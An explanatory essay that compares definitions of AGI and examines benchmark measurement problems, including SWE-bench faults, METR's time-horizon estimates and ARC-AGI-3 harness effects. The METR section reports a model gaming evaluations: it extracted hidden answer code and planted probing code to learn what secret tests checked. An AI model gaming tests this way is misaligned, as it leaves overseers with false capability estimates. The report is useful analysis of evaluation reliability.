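They reject "general" partly because of examples like Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They also argue that specialists usually outperform generalists, because a system that spreads limited energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none for each. Training a model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein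 structures, succeeded by concentrating on one problem. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the same one that folds laundry.

The slogan goes further than their argument. They accept that one system could match the specialists by sending each task to a specialized part of itself, and they cite models that already work this way. Such a system could fold both, though it might fold laundry inefficiently.

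Praising specialists is also in tension with measuring speed of learning, because a protein specialist may be unable to learn anything else. A system would score well on Goldfeder and colleagues' measure if it could produce a protein specialist one day and a laundry specialist the next. This is very close to the ability that Byrnes called general.

SAI is more precise than "general intelligence" in one respect, because a builder can't satisfy it by storing up skills in advance. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports a related point that LeCun made in 2026, that intelligence is demonstrated by solving new problems without prior training. The two ideas differ slightly, since a system might do well on its first attempt at a new problem and then improve slowly.

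But measuring adaptation doesn't avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, because the theorem is about learners. Same, Opposite and Zero all tie when we average over every function. Restricting the tasks to useful ones helps, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, and say the choice is largely separate from their argument.

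General ability isn't separate from the ranking. Suppose system P learns to predict protein structures in 2 days and to fold laundry in 20, while system Q needs 10 days and 5 days. If the two tasks count equally, P takes 11 days on average and Q takes 7.5, so Q is the faster learner. If proteins count for 80%, P takes 5.6 days and Q takes 9, so P is faster. The order changes at about 65%.

A tester also has to decide how well a system must fold laundry to count as having learned the task. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. But SAI needs a set of tasks too, because a tester can't measure how quickly a system learns without giving it tasks to learn.

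### The case against AGI as a north star

Even if Byrnes is right that there is a broad ability to work out and build what a problem needs, researchers might do better to aim at something else. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. They don't offer their own definition of AGI.

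- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they share a goal. News reports and company marketing repeat claims about AGI as if everyone knew what it was.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute. For example, one group of researchers described a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether this resembled what people mean by the word.
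- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers present a choice about values as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence, the idea behind the Legg-Hutter measure, as an example.
- **Goal lottery.** Luck or money determines which goals people adopt. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, and researchers chase top scores on popular tests because this brings prestige, even when the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in use.
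- **Generality debt.** Developers put off hard decisions by promising a tool that will do everything. An engineer normally tests a product under standard operating conditions, but it is hard to say what these are for a system that is supposed to work in any environment.
- **Normalized exclusion.** The people whom a technology affects have no say in its goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

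Generality debt seems to me the problem most specific to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data, being trainable for any task, and doing things that surprise people. A builder who promises generality without choosing one of these meanings can always point to whichever one the system happens to have.

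Other traps would exist without the goal of AGI. Researchers chased test scores in narrow fields too. One of the paper's examples of exclusion is image-recognition software, which had a narrow and fairly specific purpose. It labelled Black people as gorillas, and companies had still not properly fixed the mistake eight years later. The paper relies on examples and earlier criticism, and doesn't compare groups that aim at AGI with similar groups that don't. It makes a good case that the traps exist, but a weaker one that dropping AGI as a goal would get researchers out of them.

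Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. The most important for a builder is that researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms, so that other people can judge whether the goals are worthwhile and whether a system has met them. The second is that the field should pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly among projects. The third is that users, data workers, experts from other fields and people the technology affects should help choose the goals.

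If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That target is at least as vague as AGI. They would answer that there are established ways to check whether a tool meets the needs of a particular group, such as patients. That's true, but these methods help only after someone has chosen the group and the need.

### Can a science do without a clear goal?

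One reply is that sciences often advance before they define their central terms. People were building thermometers in the early 1600s, but no one defined temperature independently of any particular material until the mid-1800s. Waiting for that definition would have been a mistake, since the measurements helped to produce it.

Mercury and alcohol thermometers may give slightly different readings, but they nearly always agree about which of two baths is hotter. A water thermometer would put some baths in the wrong order, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. People could notice this because the other liquids agreed with each other. Measures of intelligence often disagree about the *order* of two systems, as prediction and usefulness do, and AI has no group of trusted instruments to settle which measure is wrong.

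Psychology is a closer comparison. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn AI researchers who claim to measure intelligence that psychologists have studied it in humans for generations without agreeing on what it is. But psychologists still established that people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. The lack of a clear concept has kept them arguing about what that finding means.

Another reply is that a loose goal can bring varied work together. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had made their field too narrow, and that the term reminded people of the original ambition. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considers it a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing important work and those supposedly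 wasting their time, even though work on games and other narrow goals later helped AI advance.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that contested ideas aren't bad in themselves, and mention the argument that disagreement over what "privacy" means is healthy because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. They also grant that a shared goal can be crucial when people have to act together, as with climate change, and that someone might improve the definition of AGI enough to avoid the traps. They still prefer to drop AGI, because the wish for one unifying vision conflicts with pursuing many specific goals, and because the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. Gopnik similarly calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

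Both sides can be right if the term is used for two purposes. A loose phrase can attract people to a conference and get them to read each other's work, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which of two designs to fund. It also becomes a problem when a company announces that it is closer to AGI and assumes that everyone would measure progress in the same way.

Narrow goals don't avoid value judgments either. Suppose a hospital wants software to find tumours in 1,000 scans, ten of which contain one. System A finds nine tumours and raises 50 false alarms. System B finds seven and raises five. If missing a tumour is as bad as 20 false alarms, A's mistakes are equivalent to 70 false alarms and B's to 65, so B is better. If it is as bad as 30, the totals are 80 and 95, and A is better. "Find tumours in scans" is a very specific goal by the standards of this debate, but it still leaves open how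 to weigh missed tumours against false alarms, which matters a great deal to the patients. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably agree, since they want specific goals partly because these make such choices visible.

### Work on command

Perhaps a builder could keep generality as the goal and leave the specific tasks to the user. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, propose defining generality as the degree to which a system can do "work on command". Their example is a factory system that is assembling one product when it is ordered to stop immediately and make another. It gets a specification of the new product, most of its old tools and a few new ones, and a list of defects and kinds of waste to avoid.

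A system does work on command only if it can respond at any time to changes in its task or surroundings, obey constraints as well as pursue goals, and easily reuse what it knows from earlier tasks. It must also meet real deadlines and learn new tasks without getting worse at old ones. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that people who deny that even humans are general, such as LeCun, take too static a view. They would judge a worker by how well he copes when the job changes rather than by how many jobs he can already do.

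They also argue that a deep-learning model can't meet this standard because its weights stay fixed after training, but that doesn't follow. A universal computer's wiring is also fixed, yet it can run any program because the program is part of its input. Similarly, a language model can switch from translating a letter to summarizing it when a user asks, without changing its weights. Only a test can show whether such a model can cope with an unfamiliar set of tools before the deadline. Steunebrink and colleagues describe the design of their own system, Holon, but don't report testing it against other systems.

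Work on command addresses generality debt, since each command has to state what the user wants and what the system must avoid. It also lets the factory decide what it needs, which a developer in another city may not know. But it isn't enough to rank systems. Suppose one system switches between familiar products in ten minutes but can't use new tools at all, and another takes two hours to switch to anything. A bakery that alternates between two kinds of loaf should buy the first, and a workshop that makes prototypes should buy the second. A researcher couldn't tell from either purchase which system was closer to general intelligence.

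## Do human abilities or speed of learning supply a clearer target?

A bakery can choose its own tasks, but a researcher who wants a general ranking needs a list of tasks that doesn't come from a single customer. Psychology is one place to look, because people are the only example of general intelligence we have and psychologists have been testing their abilities for more than a century.

### Ten human abilities

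In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They measure ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. They derived the ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They applied the measure to two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

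| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | everything from recognizing letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
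| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's website in August 2026, so the scores show how the measure works but not how well current systems perform.

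They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions and recommend rephrasing questions to catch a system whose developer trained it on the answers. They acknowledge the drawback that two people may grade the same system differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. But with equal weights, the score depends on how we divide abilities into areas. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the definition's co-authors. In that list, storing and retrieving long-term memories are a single ability. If we merge those two areas in the table and weight the resulting nine equally, GPT-5 scores 61% instead of 57%.

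McGrew's list also includes six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these out because they want to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the total score to sensorimotor skill. A program with perfect cognitive scores and no body could count as an AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but get only 50% on this one.

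In seven of the ten areas, the parts have unequal weights. Transcribing speech is worth 4%, while "adaptation" is worth 1%. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule, such as how to sort cards, when told only whether each choice was right. Aguilera Briones points out that the underlying theory helps to fix the threshold, because AI developers can't revise the theory when it suits them. But whoever applies it to machines still has to choose the weights, adapt the human tests and decide how to combine the results.

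*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores because strength in one area can then make up for failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, and warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, so that a zero in any area makes the total zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which hides any progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The profile is more informative, but two profiles don't give a ranking unless one system is at least as good in every area.

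### Levels and profiles

Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an earlier scheme in 2023. It separates narrow systems from general ones and sorts them by how well they perform, on a scale that Scientific American gives as "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". The researchers rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning it was equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

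This is useful because it stops people from confusing a superhuman chess program with a general system. But Morris and her co-authors didn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must do to count as general, or how to measure the human level. The scheme also doesn't rank a superhuman chess program against an emerging general system, because they differ on both dimensions.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, try to fill some of these gaps. This is also a Google DeepMind project, and its authors include Morris and Shane Legg, who helped to devise the Legg-Hutter measure. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

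- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or movements)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, a tester gives the system and a large sample of people the same private tasks under the same conditions, then reports what percentage of the people the system beats. The sample should represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education.

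Burnell and colleagues therefore say which humans they mean, a detail that many definitions omit. They don't combine the ten results into one score or set a single threshold for AGI, but they describe some possible profiles, including one in which a system scores above the human median in all ten faculties. That standard is much higher than an ordinary person's performance. If results follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would meet it.

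Percentages also can't distinguish between systems that beat everyone in the sample. If one program can multiply 100-digit numbers without tools and another can multiply 1,000-digit numbers, both get the same percentage.

The scheme isn't ready to use because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

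The two groups also disagree about what to test. A model that can't retain anything by itself might write notes to a file and search them the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notes would count. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that searching a database is no substitute for an integrated memory. Yet the note-taking model could answer some of their sample questions, such as what address the user mentioned earlier that day, and a grader would have to decide whether to give it credit.

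### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition avoids any theory of the mind, since customers and employers decide which work is valuable. Unlike a list of abilities, it might also cover a large collection of specialized programs, even if none of them could do more than one job, because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

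The definition leaves open how to measure "most". Suppose a town pays for 60 hours of nursing at $20 an hour and 40 hours of bookkeeping at $60. A program that outperforms people only at bookkeeping does 40% of the work by hours but two thirds by value. If the program then lowers the price of bookkeeping to $5 an hour, the same 40 hours are worth $200 and the nursing is still worth $1,200, so the program does only 14% of the work by value. Unless someone fixes the prices in advance, a system can move away from the target by making the work it does cheaper.

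The definition also doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that company definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a random person or the average. They also describe a more explicit economic test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would declare "transformative AI", his preferred term, once agents pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

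For several years, money depended more directly on the word "AGI". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) traces the later history of the companies' AGI clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The $100 billion profit threshold for AGI comes from documents that The Information reported on in 2024, and was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The threshold is precise, but it measures profit rather than general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

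OpenAI (2025) announced a different procedure that October. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Several things depended on the answer:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last only until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
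- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 in any case. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a threshold like this may encourage postponement and vagueness about what systems can do. The panel made the procedure clearer, but the announcement didn't explain how the panel would recognize AGI.

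The terms changed again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September 2026 that AGI no longer triggered any contract terms. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" while welcoming journalists to "the AGI era". The charter's definition of AGI was still on OpenAI's website in August, but nobody had to apply it before Brockman could declare that era.

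In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI now proposes basing safety thresholds on perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text rather than how well it performs work. It is 2 raised to the model's average log loss in bits per token, so a loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of $2^3=8$, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI therefore defines AGI by usefulness but proposes to track capability partly by prediction, and a model can improve at one faster than at the other.

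### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. As Fletcher and Khan summarize the argument, a developer can "buy" performance with large amounts of data or by optimizing a system for one task. Chollet defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skills. His definition has three main parts:

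- Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has before it starts to practise. They may come from a designer or, in people, from evolution.
- Experience is the relevant new information that practice offers. If a slow learner needs to see the same thing ten times, all ten showings count.
- Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that practice leaves the system to work out for itself.

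In simplified form,

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\;\;w\times\frac{\text{difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}},$$

where $w$ is the value of reaching a chosen level of skill at a task. A task counts as zero if the system never reaches that level. If a chess test contains only positions from the practice set, its difficulty is zero, so a program that has memorized them earns nothing however well it plays.

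Bennett describes the resulting standard for AGI as the ability to acquire new skills at least as well as a human can. He points out that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, uses Kolmogorov complexity. No program can calculate this measure exactly, so a tester has to use proxies, such as the number of examples or actions a system needs. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's work, use such proxies with puzzles.

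The formula also needs a set of tasks and a value for each. Someone still has to choose them, but Chollet makes the choice visible by putting it in the formula.

Pei Wang's older definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", also emphasizes learning. To qualify as intelligent, a system has to keep learning from its surroundings with incomplete knowledge and limited time and memory. A calculator that follows a fixed procedure doesn't qualify, however useful it is. AIXI doesn't either, because it has unlimited computing power.

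Wang's own program, NARS, illustrates his definition. Bennett explains that it draws conclusions from incomplete and uncertain evidence and revises them as new evidence arrives. This gives a builder better guidance than a list of exam subjects, suggesting, for example, that a system should be able to give a provisional answer when time is short. But Wang thinks intelligence comes in degrees, and his definition alone doesn't specify how to measure them. If one robot adapts to a new warehouse in an hour and another takes a day but uses a hundredth of the electricity, we still have to decide how to weigh speed against electricity use.

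### Archive and Apprentice

Archive and Apprentice are two invented systems. Archive has a lot of knowledge but learns slowly, and it forgets anything people tell it only once. Apprentice has little knowledge but learns quickly and remembers what it learns. On Hendrycks and colleagues' list, they might score as follows.

| Ability | Archive | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10% | 2% |
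| Reading and writing | 10% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 2% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 2% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 5% | 10% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 10% |
| The other four, at 5% each | 20% | 20% |
| **Total** | **65%** | **51%** |

Archive wins because the first four rows mostly reward knowledge and skills that a system already has. It gets only half marks for reasoning because it can't discover new rules. If memory storage counted for more than about 21% of the total, and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, Apprentice would win. Apprentice would also win if we multiplied the scores instead of adding them, because Archive's zero would make its total zero.

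Suppose an AI system called Archive outperforms people at 60 of 100 equally valuable jobs, and another called Apprentice outperforms them at 5. Archive meets OpenAI's economic definition if it can work without supervision, while Apprentice falls far short. But if Apprentice masters a new job every week and Archive takes ten weeks for each, Apprentice will overtake Archive after about 61 weeks. The definition doesn't specify when to test a system or whether to let it train for the jobs first.

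To apply Chollet's measure, a tester teaches both systems to operate an unfamiliar loom. Describing how to do this well takes 100 bits of information. The lessons contain 60 of those bits, and the systems have to work out the other 40, which neither knows beforehand. Both eventually succeed.

- Archive already knows 30 of the 60 bits. It needs to see the other 30 ten times, so its experience counts as 300 bits. It scores $40/(30+300)\approx0.12$.
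- Apprentice knows 5 bits and learns the other 55 the first time. It scores $40/(5+55)\approx0.67$.

Apprentice scores much higher because Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge as well as practice. Leaving out prior knowledge can reverse the result. Suppose Archive had read so much about looms that it already knew 58 of the 60 bits, and its experience was only 20 bits. If we counted practice alone, Archive would score $40/20=2$ and Apprentice would score $40/55\approx0.73$. With prior knowledge included, Archive scores $40/(58+20)\approx0.51$, and Apprentice is still ahead.

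This matters for language models because they are trained on so much text before a test begins. A tester who counts only the examples shown during the test may mistake the effects of that training for fast learning. To apply the full formula, the tester would have to know how much of the training text was relevant to the task. Developers rarely publish all of that text, and its relevance would be hard to measure even if they did.

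Wang's definition also favours Apprentice, provided that the situation is new to both systems. When Archive can answer a question from memory, it already has all the knowledge it needs, so its answer is not evidence of intelligence in Wang's sense. Archive would still be the wiser choice for answering emergency calls tonight.

The definitions also lead to different advice about what to do next. The builder of Apprentice could raise its score on the ability list by teaching it facts. Full marks for general knowledge and mathematics would add 16 points and put it ahead of Archive, 67% to 65%. The same teaching might not raise its score on Chollet's measure. If those facts included 20 of the bits in the loom lessons, Apprentice's priors would rise from 5 to 25 and its experience would fall from 55 to 35, so its score would still be $40/60$.

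## How does an unclear target affect the measurement of progress?

When two chess programs play a match, the result directly shows which one plays better. Tests can't directly show which system is more generally intelligent while researchers disagree about the target. Each test measures a proxy, such as the number of puzzles solved or bugs fixed. A higher score may mean that a system is closer to general intelligence, or only that it has got better at those tasks.

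Proxies cause less trouble when the target is clear. A chess coach can rate players by how well they solve puzzles, check the ratings against match results, and drop any puzzles that don't predict those results. Someone who tests AI systems for general intelligence has no equivalent of match results and can only compare the scores with those from other tests that have the same problem.

### What a passed test proves

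A system that passes a test isn't necessarily generally intelligent, even if every generally intelligent system would pass it. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that inferring general intelligence from a pass is affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". In his example, knowing that cookies are missing isn't enough to know who took them.

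One of his examples is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chequered board when two opposite corners are cut off. A program could try every arrangement. It could also work out that the dominoes can't fit, because each covers one square of each colour and the missing corners have the same colour. Both methods give the right answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the program used. Only the second would be quick on a much larger board.

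Roitblat is right about the logic, but a test result can be good evidence without being proof. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system has a general method, and that systems with one pass the test 90% of the time. If the questions are well known and systems without a general method pass 60% of the time, a pass raises our estimate from 10% to only 14%. If the questions are new and systems without one pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 67%. Testers can therefore make a pass more informative by keeping their questions secret. But they can't estimate any of these percentages until they decide what counts as a general method.

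Roitblat also argues that no set of benchmarks (standard tests with known answers) can demonstrate generality, because each contains only specific problems. That seems too strong. Pollsters learn about millions of voters from a random sample of a thousand, and we could likewise learn how a system performs on a whole collection of tasks by testing it on a random sample of them. But unlike pollsters, who know who the voters are, AGI researchers haven't agreed on a collection of tasks to sample.

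### Do tests measure what their names suggest?

In psychology, a test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well developers of language-model benchmarks establish this. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered the same list of questions about each one.

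About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, which left only about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

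Many benchmarks also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with an exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can work with harder numbers.

The review's sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately well. The reviewers also judged only how carefully people designed their tests, not how the tests behave.

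In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or barely separated the models, then compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't.

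BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

A developer who reports high scores on both reasoning and knowledge tests may therefore have reported much the same thing twice. The tests aren't necessarily faulty. Perhaps models that know more also reason better, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate out any general ability that might underlie both.

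### A coding test with faulty answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. A model reads a description of a real bug or missing feature and has to change the program's code without seeing the tests that check its work. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each problem, and AI developers widely used it to show progress. By early 2026 improvement had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

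OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check repairs to three bugs, but the description covers only one.

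If nobody can solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest score a model can get without it is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already within three percentage points of that.

Scores also rose because the problems come from public code, which developers use to train models. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled a detail that the tests required but the description left out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

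OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation too, estimating that about 30% of the new tasks were broken. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks to be broken, leaving 482 sound ones, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. An automated review found only 200 broken tasks, but even by that count the model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of the broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete repair.

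These are measurement errors. Anyone who reads the `get_annotation` problem can see that the test rejects correct work, and a better test would fix this. One can recognize such an error by asking whether people who knew everything that happened during a test would agree on the score. If they would still disagree, the problem is the target, and a more careful test won't help.

### Eleven hours or 270

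METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarizes a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of software task at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that it couldn't get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

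METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. The estimate depends on how we treat such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
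|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70%, so its horizon is above 16 hours. If we leave out the four attempts that involved cheating, it succeeds on three of six, which puts its horizon at exactly 16 hours, but that estimate is based on only six attempts.

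According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate would put Sol far ahead, but a fair comparison would have to treat the other models' cheating the same way.

METR could fix part of this by closing the leaks that let a model pass a task without solving it. It also suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. But even people who had watched every attempt could disagree about which ones to count as successes. A customer who wants working software gains nothing from a program that copies the expected answer, but a security tester checking whether a model can break out of its restrictions would count the same attempt as a success.

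METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to test how efficiently a system learns, in the spirit of Chollet's definition of intelligence.

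In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal set-up, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning, among others:

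| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. With reasoning turned off, Astra did better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Clearly labeling each score with the harness used prevents this measurement mistake.

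We can't tell from labels which of Astra's two scores to use. In the Standard harness, Astra can take notes but loses its reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter gives the better measure if we count memory as part of the system, while the Standard harness is better for finding out what the model can do with very little help. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, but it now reports both scores. The choice of harness also affects comparisons between companies. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. So Astra's large lead in the Standard harness nearly disappears when each model uses software made to help it.

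ARC Prize could read the notes that Astra wrote during the games, which partly answers Roitblat's worry about methods. The notes used a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and the next few moves, which is good evidence that Astra was working out how each game functioned. However, the Provider Adapter, the harness with the higher scores, preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so ARC Prize can learn less about the method from it.

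ARC Prize also reports that Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it isn't an easy standard. But efficiency can also be measured by cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost about 0.07 cents. These figures differ by a factor of about 19,000. A machine that spent $1 on a game would be more efficient than the players if their cost is measured by pay, but far less efficient if it is measured by electricity.

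### Has AGI arrived?

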